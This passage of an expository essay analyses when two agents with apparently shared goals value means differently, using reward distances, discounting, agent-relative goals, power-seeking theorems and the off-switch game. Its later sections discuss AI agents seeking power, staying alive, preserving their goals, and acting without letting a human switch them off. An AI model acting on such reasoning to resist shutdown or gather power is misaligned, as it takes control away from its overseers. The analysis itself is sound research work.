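| Different multiple at each state | may differ | may differ |
| Same order of rewards, different gaps | may differ | may differ |

Agents may also have to compare whole courses of events that begin in different places, or gambles over them. Skalse and colleagues show that these preferences stay the same under positive scaling and under potential-based bonuses whose potential is equal at all possible starting states. In the corridor, the potential is not the same at all three cells, so A and H would choose different starting points if they could start at any of them.

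*STARC* (2023) builds on these classes to define a family of distances between reward functions, and shows that two functions are close if and only if they rank policies in a similar order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, which is roughly the most reward H could lose if A switched to a policy that is at least as good by A's reward.

The calculation first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based bonuses. It then scales both functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 0 means that the two functions rank policies in nearly the same order, and a distance near 1 means nearly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If H and A start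 from a fixed cell in the corridor, the distance between their reward functions is 0, although their rewards have a correlation of −0.97.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any measure with the same guarantees must treat two reward functions as equal exactly when they rank policies in the same order. A correlation between rewards cannot do this, because it doesn't depend on how the world moves from one state to another. The correlation between two fixed lists of rewards is the same in every world, but the lists may rank policies in the same order in one world and in opposite orders in another.

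### Almost the same goal

Harris and Suo used a correlation coefficient to describe the goals in their gridworld, but warned against relying on one in real applications. Two sets of rewards can be highly correlated overall even if A's highest rewards fall on H's worst states. An agent that pursues its goal well heads for its highest rewards, so the few states where the agents disagree can determine the outcome.

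For example, suppose 100 states give H rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. A's rewards are the same, except that H's worst state gives A a reward of 1. The correlation between their rewards is about 0.94. If A can go to any state and stay there, it goes to the one that gives H a reward of 0. With 1,000 states whose rewards are evenly spaced in the same way, the correlation rises to 0.994 and A makes the same choice.

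In that example the agents disagree about which state is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world where things can go just as badly even though both agents give the highest reward to the same state. A's only fault is that it values a useful means slightly for its own sake.

Their world has three states:

- The common state pays H 0. From here the agent can try to move on, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε.
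- The instrumental goal costs H 1 per step. The agent can stay here or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal pays H a large reward M, after which the agent always returns to the common state.

H wants the highest average reward per step over the long run, with no discounting. Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It gets 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

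Without discounting, the value of a state is the extra reward an agent can expect from starting there, compared with the long-run average. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal is worth about 97.1 and the terminal goal about 99.0. The instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself but almost as valuable as the terminal goal, because the reward of 100 comes right after it.

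Now suppose that A's reward mixes a little of this value into H's reward:

R_A(s) = (1 − m) × R_H(s) + m × V_H(s)

Marklund and colleagues call the weight m the degree of conflation. Their definition also allows A's reward to differ from this mixture by a positive multiple and a constant. With m = 0.05, the figures are:

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for H | 0 | −1 | 100 |
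| Value for H | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Reward for A | 0 | 3.9 | 99.95 |

The correlation between the two agents' rewards across the three states is about 0.999. But A can earn 3.9 per step by staying at the instrumental goal, and only (3.9 + 99.95)/102, or about 1.02, per step by making the full round. So A goes to the instrumental goal and stays there forever, and H gets −1 per step.

Potential-based shaping gives A a bonus for reaching a useful state and takes it back when A leaves. In the three-state world, A instead receives the extra reward at every step it spends at the instrumental goal, so it has no reason to use the means for its purpose.

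Marklund and colleagues prove that if the mixing weight m stays above any fixed positive level, however small, A's best policy gives H the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, their condition for this outcome holds once m exceeds about 2%. If half of attempts to leave the common state succeed (ε = 0.5), m has to exceed about 58%. The same degree of mixing can therefore be disastrous in one world and harmless in another. They identify two features that make a world sensitive to mixing: high rewards that the agent cannot collect often, and valuable states that give little reward but where it can spend as much time as it likes.

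The theorem covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. It also assumes that A finds the best policy for its mixed reward. A might do less harm if it learned imperfectly, or if H could redirect it after seeing it stuck.

Such mixing could arise when a machine learns a goal from a person's choices. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person comparing short paths across a grid with a treasure in one corner. A common learning method assumes that the person judges each path only by the reward collected along it, which would make them indifferent between all paths that stop short of the treasure. But people tend to prefer paths that get closer to it, so the method wrongly infers that they value closeness for its own sake.

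Marklund and colleagues work out an extreme case in which the person compares single steps, judges each by the reward so far plus the value of the state it leads to, and provides unlimited data. The method then learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function. This corresponds to m = 1, so in the three-state world with ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 produces the worst outcome.

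Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues use the game to illustrate their mechanism, but they acknowledge that outside their model a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

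## A patient agent and an impatient one

H and A again have identical rewards, and only their discount factors differ. H is patient, with γ = 0.9, and A is impatient, with γ = 0.5. Together they tend a fruit tree. Picking the fruit ends the episode and gives both agents a reward of 1 if it is unripe or 3 if it is ripe. The fruit takes five steps to ripen, and deer will eat it before then unless the agents spend the current step building a fence.

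| Plan | H (γ = 0.9) | A (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the fruit now | 1 | 1 |
| Build the fence and pick at the next step | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Build the fence and wait until the fruit is ripe | 3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.77 | 3 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.09 |

H wants the fence and A does not, although both would choose a reward of 3 over a reward of 1 if the two came at the same time. The proof that identical rewards give identical values fails here because a reward five steps away is worth 59% of its full value to H and only 3% to A. An agent prefers the fence if its discount factor γ is above about 0.80, the point where 3γ⁵ = 1.

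Waiting will not change either agent's ranking of the two rewards. If both rewards move ten steps further into the future, each agent multiplies both of its values by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

Patience made no difference to how the agents ranked the cells when there was a single treasure and every step succeeded, but it can matter when steps can fail. Suppose a treasure worth 1 lies across a river. A boat gets there in one step but sinks half the time, which puts the treasure permanently out of reach. A bridge takes five steps and never fails. H values the boat at 0.45 and the bridge at 0.59, while A values them at 0.25 and 0.03. H would therefore rather have a map to the bridge than a boat, and A would rather have the boat.

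### Short and long horizons in a maze

Before they put two agents on a grid, Harris and Suo computed a single agent's POWER at every cell of a maze. With γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. All the junctions had about the same POWER, wherever they were in the maze. With γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle.

Two of the maze's junctions show the difference. Both offer four options, counting staying put, but the far corner of the maze is at least ten steps from the first, while no cell is more than seven steps from the second. The short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, and the far-sighted agent has more at the second. On an irregular map of 220 cells, POWER also depended on local position for a short-sighted agent and on global position for a far-sighted one.

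This pattern comes from how the POWER formula weights future rewards. A reward t steps ahead gets (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ of the total weight. At γ = 0.01, 99% of the weight falls on the next step, so little beyond the neighbouring cells matters. At γ = 0.99, the next step gets only 1%, and about 90% falls on rewards more than ten steps ahead. An agent this patient can walk to the best cell on the map and stay there, so its POWER at a given cell depends mainly on how long that walk takes.

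If H and A travel as one party and have to choose a camp before they learn their common reward function, they could settle on the central junction in the maze, since A is nearly indifferent between junctions. On other maps they would disagree. One such map has a cell with three dead-end alcoves around it and a corridor of nine cells leading away on the fourth side, and each of the 13 cells has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If A cares only about the next step, it wants to camp in the cell between the alcoves, where it can choose between five cells and has a POWER of 5/6. In the corridor its POWER would be at most 3/4. If H is patient enough always to walk to the best cell, it wants to camp three cells down the corridor, where the best cell is on average 3.0 steps away, compared with 3.7 from the cell between the alcoves.

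The two agents have different amounts at stake. Camping in the corridor lowers A's POWER by a tenth. Camping among the alcoves adds less than one step to H's walk on average, which lowers its POWER by only a tiny fraction if γ is close to 1. The heat maps from the maze can make this difference hard to see. In the animation that runs through the discount factors, the colours in each frame stretch from the lowest to the highest POWER, so a small gap can look as dramatic as a large one.

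Harris and Suo took the concentration of POWER as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for the same few cells, but cautioned that single-agent experiments could not settle the matter. In the basic version of their two-agent maze, far-sighted agents instead conflicted less than short-sighted ones. Both agents in each of those runs had the same discount factor, so the results are not direct evidence about a patient agent paired with an impatient one.

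### Whether patience belongs to the goal

Someone might object that H and A never had the same goal, because an agent's goal is the whole discounted sum, and two agents with different discount factors are maximising different sums. There is a good case for this view, since a list of rewards doesn't by itself rank the plans for the fruit tree. We can't compare 1 now with 3 later until we specify how much delay reduces a reward's value. Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), a founding paper on such decision problems, specifies the discount factor as part of the problem, alongside the income from each action.

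The line between an agent's reward function and its patience can also be arbitrary. Suppose a third agent has γ = 0.81 and squares all of H's rewards, so that unripe fruit is worth 1 to it and ripe fruit 9. It values waiting at 9 × 0.81⁵ ≈ 3.14, which is the square of H's 1.77. As long as each plan leads with certainty to one reward at one moment, this agent ranks all plans exactly as H does, though its rewards and patience are different. Their rankings can differ only when the plans include gambles or more than one reward.

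On the other view, the goal is the reward function alone, which is closer to how people speak. Two foresters who both want a tall wood share a goal even if one is in more of a hurry. This view is especially natural when γ reflects a risk that the process will end. An agent that discounts by γ expects the same total reward as one that does not discount but continues with probability γ after each step. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, used this equivalence to create patient and impatient players in a laboratory by giving each player a fixed chance of remaining in the game after every round.

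If A's discount factor of 0.5 is a belief that the world has an even chance of ending at each step, then H and A disagree about a fact, and evidence could resolve the disagreement. If it is A's chance of surviving to benefit, both agents can be right and still discount differently. Married couples can differ in this way. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his.

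The fruit tree is a counterexample to the claim that a shared goal implies shared means if the goal is the reward function, but not if the goal is the discounted sum. The first view seems to better fit agents who "want the same final outcome", since H and A agree about every outcome and differ only in how much the wait matters to them. But on either view, predicting whether A will help build the fence requires knowing its discount factor.

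### When both agents are patient enough

Two agents can also differ in patience and still make the same choice. H and A disagree about the fruit tree only because the switching point of 0.80 lies between their discount factors. Two agents with γ = 0.85 and γ = 0.99 would both build the fence, and two with γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.7 would both pick the fruit at once.

Blackwell proved a general version of the agreement between patient agents. According to Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, any decision process with finitely many states and actions has a rule that assigns one fixed action to each state and is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Since H and A have identical rewards, each can treat choosing a joint policy as a problem of this kind. If both discount factors are close enough to 1, the same joint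 policy is optimal for both agents.

Under a fixed rule, the value of a state is one polynomial in the discount factor γ divided by another. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or cross at only finitely many values of γ, and a finite problem has only finitely many fixed rules. So there is some value of γ below 1 after which the ranking of the rules at each state stops changing. The same argument applies to the best attainable values of states and options, so their ranking also stops changing as γ approaches 1. Sufficiently patient agents with identical rewards therefore rank all their means the same way, even though they assign them different values.

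How patient an agent must be depends on the world. If the fruit took fifty steps to ripen, the threshold discount factor would rise from 0.80 to about 0.98. If it took five steps but ripe fruit gave a reward of only 1.01, the threshold would be about 0.998. No discount factor below 1 is high enough for every finite world.

The result can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a tree never stops growing, and picking its fruit after t steps gives a reward of t. An agent with γ = 0.9 does best to pick after nine or ten steps, which are equally good. An agent with γ = 0.99 does best to wait 99 or 100 steps, and more patient agents wait longer still. So two agents with different discount factors can disagree however patient they both are. For finite problems where the agents cannot see the whole state, Rosenberg and colleagues prove a weaker result, that for any chosen margin there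 is a strategy that comes within that margin of the best for all discount factors close enough to 1.

### Trading early rewards for later ones

Economists have studied partners with unequal patience mainly in repeated games, where the players face the same choice in every round. If both players get equal payoffs in each round, unequal patience causes no conflict, because both want the highest payoff every time. The fruit tree is different because picking now removes the chance to pick later. Conflict can also arise when the players' payoffs differ, but then their unequal patience can help them.

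Lehrer and Pauzner showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (1999) that players who differ in patience can both gain by trading payoffs across time. If two players are equally patient, their long-run payoffs are always an average of the payoffs available in single rounds. If one is more patient, they can do better than any such average by giving the earlier payoffs to the impatient player and the later ones to the patient player.

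The experiment by Agranov and colleagues shows how large the gain can be. In each round, one player got 6 points and the other got 1 if they coordinated, and both got nothing if they didn't. The outcome they coordinated on determined who got the 6. One player had a discount factor of 0.3 and the other 0.9. The best plan for their combined payoff gives the impatient player the 6 for two rounds and the patient player the 6 from then on. As a weighted average per round, the impatient player gets 0.91 × 6 + 0.09 × 1 = 5.55 and the patient one gets 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.05. These averages add up to 10.6, although the two players' points in any single round add up to at most 7.

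People found this plan without much trouble. They could chat before each game. In nearly all games between such unequal partners, the impatient player got the 6 for the first two or three rounds and the patient player got it afterwards. Even a small difference in discount factors (0.3 against 0.4) helped, because it settled who should go first. Pairs who both had a factor of 0.3 failed to coordinate more often.

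But a trade that benefits both players at the start may not last. Lehrer and Pauzner found that some trades cannot be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are, even if each player gets at least as much overall as it could secure alone. Once the impatient player has received its early rewards, it considers only future ones, and may do better by abandoning the trade. Players in the laboratory game had no such temptation, because a player who broke the pattern alone got 0 instead of 1.

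### Choosing together

H and A cannot make this kind of trade over the fruit tree, because every reward goes to both of them. They have to settle on one plan. An obvious way is to add up the values they each assign to each plan and pick the plan with the highest total.

Jackson and Yariv show what goes wrong with a couple they name Constantine and Patience. The two get identical utility from whatever the household consumes, but Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience 0.8. They can have 10 units of utility on one day or 15 on the day after:

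| Choice | Total for the earlier 10 | Total for the later 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 today or 15 tomorrow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 |
| 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 |

Today the couple plan to wait for the 15 on the day after tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, they face the choice in the first row and take the 10. The couple change their mind even though Constantine always wanted the earlier reward and Patience always wanted the later one. H and A would do the same with the fruit tree. They would pick the fruit if it were available now (2 to 1.87), but would plan to let it ripen if the whole choice were one step ahead (1.64 to 1.4).

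Giving the group a discount factor halfway between its members' does not solve the problem. Suppose one agent cares only about the first of three days (γ = 0) and another weighs all three equally (γ = 1), and they can receive daily rewards of either 10, 10 and 10 or 11, 4 and 16. Both agents prefer the second series, the first by 11 to 10 and the other by 31 to 30. A planner with γ = 0.5 values the first series at 17.5 and the second at 17, so it chooses the series that neither agent prefers.

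Jackson and Yariv prove that the difficulty is general. Suppose a group's ranking of plans respects unanimous preferences and stays the same when the plans move in time. If the members all have different discount factors, the ranking must match that of one member, called a dictator. This holds even when everyone gets the same utility from the same consumption. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports an experiment in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers were more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones, and fewer than 2% chose consistently over time.

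Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that a group can stick to its plans without a dictator. They drop the theorem's assumption that the group uses the same ranking on every date. Instead, each member's weight is multiplied every day by that member's own discount factor. Constantine and Patience start with equal weights. A day later their weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8, and after five days Patience has about 91% of the total weight. When tomorrow comes, the 10 is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 13 and the 15 is worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.35, so the couple wait as planned.

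The group can make this shift and still care about Constantine as much as before. Millner and Heal point out that the same choices follow from constant weights if each person's welfare is counted over the whole period, including the days already past. But on any day when Constantine could decide alone, he would take the 10 at once, so the plan survives only if he accepts his shrinking influence or cannot regain it.

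## One tool, two agents: different abilities and goals that mention oneself

H and A are equally patient again, but they now differ in skill. They have one drill, which lasts for one attempt at a well. A has a 90% chance of striking water with it, and H has a 50% chance. If water is worth 1 and delays don't matter, the drill's expected value is 0.9 if A uses it and 0.5 if H does. Whether they agree about who should have the drill depends on whether each wants water to be found by either of them or wants to find it itself.

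### Credit for anyone's work

Suppose both agents receive 1 if either of them strikes water, and whoever holds the drill will use it. The joint state "A holds the drill" is worth 0.9 to both agents, "H holds the drill" is worth 0.5 to both, and "nobody holds the drill" is worth 0. Equal values do not require equal ability, because the transition probabilities of the joint world already describe what each agent can do. H therefore uses A's success rate in its calculations just as A does.

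Yet "get the drill" is good advice for A and bad advice for H. If the drill lies between them and H grabs it first, the chance of water falls from 0.9 to 0.5. H should leave it for A, or hand it over if H already has it. If the drill breaks during the handover with probability q, handing it over gives a 0.9 × (1 − q) chance of water. This is more than 0.5 as long as q is below about 44%, so both agents would accept any risk below that.

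So the two agents have "identical instrumental preferences" over joint states, but not over what each of them should do. With two agents, an option is a joint action such as "A takes the drill and H steps aside". H and A value this option equally, but each carries out only its own half, and the halves differ. Even on the 3×3 grid, where both agents had the same moves, H slightly preferred A to have the central cell.

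H's ranking of its own states is also less definite than its ranking of joint states, because it depends on what A does. If H does not hold the drill, the result is worth 0.9 if A holds it and nothing if nobody does. If p is the probability that A picks up the drill when H leaves it, leaving it is worth 0.9p. Taking it is worth 0.5, so leaving it is better only if p is above 5/9.

Whether H should drill also depends on how far away A is. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose H could drill at once while A needs t steps to arrive. Waiting for A is worth 0.9ᵗ × 0.9, which is 0.53 for five steps and 0.48 for six. H and A therefore agree that H should wait if A is at most five steps away and drill otherwise.

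### Credit for one's own work

Now suppose an agent receives 1 only if it strikes the water itself. The rule reads the same for both agents, but it gives them different rewards in the same joint state:

| Joint state | Credit for anyone's work, both agents | Credit for own work, H | Credit for own work, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds the drill | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| H holds the drill | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
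| Nobody holds it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the new rule, each agent most prefers to have the drill itself. "Get the drill" is now good advice for both, but only one can succeed, so they compete. They might still reach an agreement if they could share the proceeds. A could promise H two thirds of its reward, which would give H an expected 0.6 and leave A with 0.3. H would then want A to have the drill.

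A reaches for the drill under both rules, so an observer can't tell from that alone whether the agents share a goal. H's reaction is more informative because H lets go under one rule and holds on under the other.

*Frege on Demonstratives* (Perry 1977) gives an example with the same pattern. If two hikers each think "a bear is about to attack me", both curl up and lie still, although their thoughts are about different people. If both believe that the bear is about to attack the first hiker, they share a belief, but the first curls up and the second runs for help. The agents resemble the hikers in the first case when each gets credit only for its own work, and those in the second when each gets credit for anyone's work.

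### Common aims and separate aims

The standard terms for the difference between the two rules are agent-neutral and agent-relative. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. An agent-neutral theory might give everyone the aim of reducing the amount of coercion in the world, while an agent-relative theory might give each person the aim of not coercing anyone themselves. The two conflict when a person could prevent several acts of coercion by committing one.

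The distinction carries over to goals. "That someone strikes water" is an agent-neutral goal, and "that I strike water" is an agent-relative one. *Reasons for Action*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains a test that the philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed in 1970. Write the rule for any agent p, and see whether p appears in the condition that gives p a reason to act:

- p has a reason to do whatever will lead to someone striking water.
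- p has a reason to do whatever will lead to p striking water.

The second rule gives H and A different aims because its condition contains p. It can be mistaken for a shared goal because, like the first rule, it applies to everyone in the same words.

Parfit shows that agents with separate aims can all pursue them successfully and all end up worse off. Suppose there are now two drills, each good for one well. H holds one that yields 0.5 in H's hands and 0.9 in A's. A holds one that yields 0.5 in A's hands and 0.9 in H's. Each must decide whether to keep its drill or give it away before learning what the other has done. If each gets credit only for its own work, the expected rewards are:

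| | A keeps its drill | A gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| H keeps its drill | H 0.5, A 0.5 | H 1.4, A 0 |
| H gives it away | H 0, A 1.4 | H 0.9, A 0.9 |

H does better by keeping its drill whatever A does, since 0.5 is more than 0 and 1.4 is more than 0.9, and the same is true for A. So both keep their drills and get 0.5 each, although they would have got 0.9 each by swapping. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents get credit for all the water, two gifts are worth 1.8 to each agent, one gift is worth 1.4, and no gifts are worth 1.0. Giving is then better whatever the other agent does, so there is no dilemma.

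The dilemma also depends on neither agent's choice affecting the other's. Parfit thinks two people seldom face a true dilemma of this kind, because they can usually see what the other does or expect to meet again. If H's gift today would make A more generous tomorrow, keeping the drill may no longer be better for H.

Parfit argues that common aims can never be self-defeating in this direct way. If the agents have together produced the best outcome, none of them could have improved it by acting differently, so each has already done what the common aim required. He concedes that a common aim may still fail to direct people towards the best outcome. This can happen with the single drill, even when both agents' goals count anyone's work, if the drill breaks when both grab it. If A expects H to grab it, A should stand back, and if H expects A to stand back, H should grab it. They then get 0.5,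 although they would get 0.9 if they swapped roles. Like the coin-tossing agents who meet only half the time, neither can do better by changing only its own action.

### Knowing which agent one is

An agent can know the joint state without knowing whether it is H or A. Perry illustrates this with a man with amnesia in a library. The man can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning that the biography is about him or which aisle he is standing in.

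Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes the idea further by imagining two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest, who know every fact about their world but not which of the two they are. Suppose that H and A, with their single drill, likewise know the whole table of values but not which agent they are. If they get credit for anyone's work, each knows that it wants A to hold the drill but not whether to reach for it.

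If each agent gets credit only for its own work and doesn't know whether it is H or A, it doesn't know which joint state it wants. But if each thinks it is equally likely to be either one, "A holds the drill" is worth half of 0.9, or 0.45, and "H holds the drill" is worth half of 0.5, or 0.25. Both agents then want A to have the drill, but they disagree once they learn who they are.

Lewis concludes that what a person believes or wants is best understood as a property, something an individual can have or lack. Wanting A to hold the drill is wanting the property of living in a world where A holds it, which everyone in such a world has. Wanting to hold the drill oneself is wanting the property of holding it, which one inhabitant of a world may have and another may lack. Two agents competing for the drill therefore have "the same goal" in the precise sense that they want the same property, even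 though they cannot both have it in the same world.

Goals that don't mention their owner are a problem for this account. In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) objects that many desires rank outcomes in which the person with the desire does not exist. H may prefer a world without H where someone finds water to a world without H where nobody does, but H cannot have the property of living in either world. A reward function over joint states avoids the problem, because it can assign a number to a state whether or not H is in it.

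### A swimmer and a flier in separate worlds

Differences in ability can change rankings when each agent has a world to itself. Let H be a swimmer and A a flier, each alone on its own copy of the same coast. They have the same discount factor, 0.9, and the same reward function, which gives 1 for reaching an island. The episode ends when the agent reaches the island.

The flier needs two steps to reach the island from the harbour and one from the cliff top. The swimmer needs ten steps from the harbour, or three with a boat, and has to spend two steps climbing down if it starts on the cliff. The values are:

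| Starting point | Swimmer | Flier |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour, with a boat | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Harbour, no boat | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Cliff top, boat in the harbour | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.9 |

A boat more than doubles the value of the harbour for the swimmer and adds nothing for the flier. The swimmer would take up to six steps to fetch one, while the flier wouldn't take any. The swimmer would also rather start at the harbour with a boat than at the cliff top, and the flier prefers the reverse.

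Their rewards are identical, so they disagree only because their transition probabilities differ. The action "enter the water and head for the island" leads to different next states for the two bodies.

In the drill example, both agents shared one world, and their difference in skill was part of it. Suppose the swimmer and the flier also share a world, where they start in the same harbour and each receives 1 once both have reached the island. The swimmer is slower, so a boat now raises the value of their position from 0.35 to 0.73 for both agents, and the flier wants the boat so that the swimmer can use it.

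### Power for whom

The idea that most goals make power useful goes back to Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, who wrote about artificial agents. As Tarsney summarises it, nearly any goal gives an agent reason to stay alive, keep its goals unchanged and gather resources and information. He notes that the two papers contain little about power as such, but that many if not all of these aims are ways of getting or keeping it.

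A machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, as a common illustration goes, but if H and A both want someone to fetch it, A can do so when H is dead. H's survival matters to that goal only if H can contribute something that A can't. If the goal counts work done by anyone, H might be useful as a backup driller. If A breaks down one time in ten before it can use the drill, having H there to take over adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

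Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines. The first is that, for a wide range of goals, certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to come about. The second is that many agents will pursue those things. Thorstad doubts that the second follows from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he were sure to get away with it. The drill example gives a different reason for doubt, which applies even to an agent with a single goal. H's goal is more likely to come about if H has the drill than if nobody does, but H shouldn't pursue it when A can have it instead.

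Whether power is useful to H therefore depends on whether "power" means H's own power or the power of whoever serves H's goal. Tarsney measures an agent's own power. Each plan open to an agent gives certain odds for the final outcomes. Situation X gives the agent more power than situation Y if X offers every set of odds that Y offers and some others. He proves that an agent with a randomly drawn goal is then more likely to choose X than Y.

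Suppose the agents get credit for anyone's work. If A holds the drill and is certain to use it, the chance of water is 0.9 whatever H does. If H holds the drill and can safely hand it over, H can set the chance anywhere from 0 to 0.9 by leaving the drill idle, handing it over or choosing between the two at random. Holding the drill gives H more power, but H values both situations at 0.9 because the additional options all give a lower chance of water.

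Now suppose the drill breaks in one handover out of ten. If H holds it, H can bring about any chance of water from 0 to 0.81, but not the 0.9 chance H gets when A holds it. Neither situation offers everything the other does, so this comparison cannot rank them by power. H still wants A to hold the drill, because H's goal ranks that situation higher.

A looser comparison in Tarsney's paper treats the outcomes as interchangeable, so a 0.9 chance of water counts the same as a 0.9 chance of dry ground. By this standard, H has more power if it holds the drill, because it can then bring about a 0.9 chance of dry ground. But the ranking no longer predicts which situation an agent will choose, because an agent with a random goal is as likely to want water, and prefer that A hold the drill, as to want dry ground, and prefer to hold the drill and leave it idle. Tarsney proves that under this comparison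 an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power as the one with less, but not always more likely.

Tarsney proves that we cannot rank every pair of options by power unless we know more about the agents' goals. A case with three possible outcomes shows why. A veto rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and leaves the others with a chance of ½ each. A nudge raises the chance of one outcome to ⅗ and leaves the others at ⅕ each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the veto and 0.8 from the nudge. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 0.5 from the veto and 0.6 from the nudge. Which option most agents would choose therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common. If H and A have the same agent-neutral goal, they can still agree on which option A should have,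 even though neither option gives more power in general.

Tarsney's own example of power without rivalry is a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with anything another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. This power comes from their willingness to defer rather than from their common taste. If they all insisted on mushrooms and green peppers, none of them could get a different pizza, but they would all get the one they wanted. Similarly, when A holds the drill and is certain to use it, H has no influence over the outcome and still gets 0.9.

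The POWER measure in the 2022 experiments is closer to the second kind of power, because it counts H's reward regardless of which agent brings it about. Measured by Tarsney's sets of odds, H's power would include only what H could change by its own choices.

The two kinds of power also differ when one agent can gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that almost every goal makes such power attractive, so the gaps in his ranking matter less here. But if H wants someone to strike water, and A is certain to use the power for that shared goal, then A having the power is worth as much to H as H having it. If H doubts that A shares the goal, H has more reason to want the power for itself. And if H wants to be the one who strikes water, A's power could be worth nothing to H, because A could keep every drill.

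## The file-deletion game: same payoff, different information

H and A can have the same goal, the same patience and full knowledge of each other's abilities, and still value an option differently because they have seen different things. Two doctors may both want a patient to recover but disagree about operating because one has examined the patient and the other has read the scan. Game theorists have studied this in small games where A can act, stop or ask H first, and both agents always receive the same payoff.

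### Why A asks an H who knows more

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot, here A, deciding whether to take one action. A can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose it to H and wait. If A waits, H either allows the action or switches A off. Both agents get U if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't. H knows U, while A knows only the probability of each possible value.

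Suppose A thinks U is +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0 to A, and stopping is worth 0. If A asks, H allows the action when U is +3 and stops it when U is −2, so asking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if H chooses rationally, asking is never worse than acting or stopping, and is strictly better whenever A thinks the action could turn out good or bad. They compare this to the rule that free information never hurts a decision-maker. Even when A is 99% sure the action will yield +3, asking is worth 2.97 and acting 2.95.

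H and A value the action itself differently in this game. If U is −2, H values "A acts" at −2, while A values it at 1.0. But they never disagree about whether A should ask and let H decide. When U is −2, H values asking at 0, which is better than −2. When U is +3, H is indifferent between A asking and A acting.

This agreement depends on H choosing well. If H gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 1.8 − 2.6e to A, so A should ask only if e is below about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. In the example with an expected value of 1.0, A should also act without asking if asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.8. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers how a penalty for sending messages changes the best strategy.

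The result also requires H to know everything relevant that A knows. Garber and colleagues drop this requirement in their partially observable version of the game, where each agent sees only part of the state.

### The payoffs and who sees what

In their main example, H wants to delete some files with A's help. H's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only H knows which. A has obtained some code for the job and has checked it. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only A knows which kind it is. Running the code gives both agents the following payoff, and not running it gives both 0:

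| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Deleting the files is worth more on version 2.0 because it runs faster. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on a version 2.0 computer only fails to delete the files.

If A always asks, H learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, H expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so H says no. On version 2.0, H expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so H says yes. The expected payoff is therefore (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

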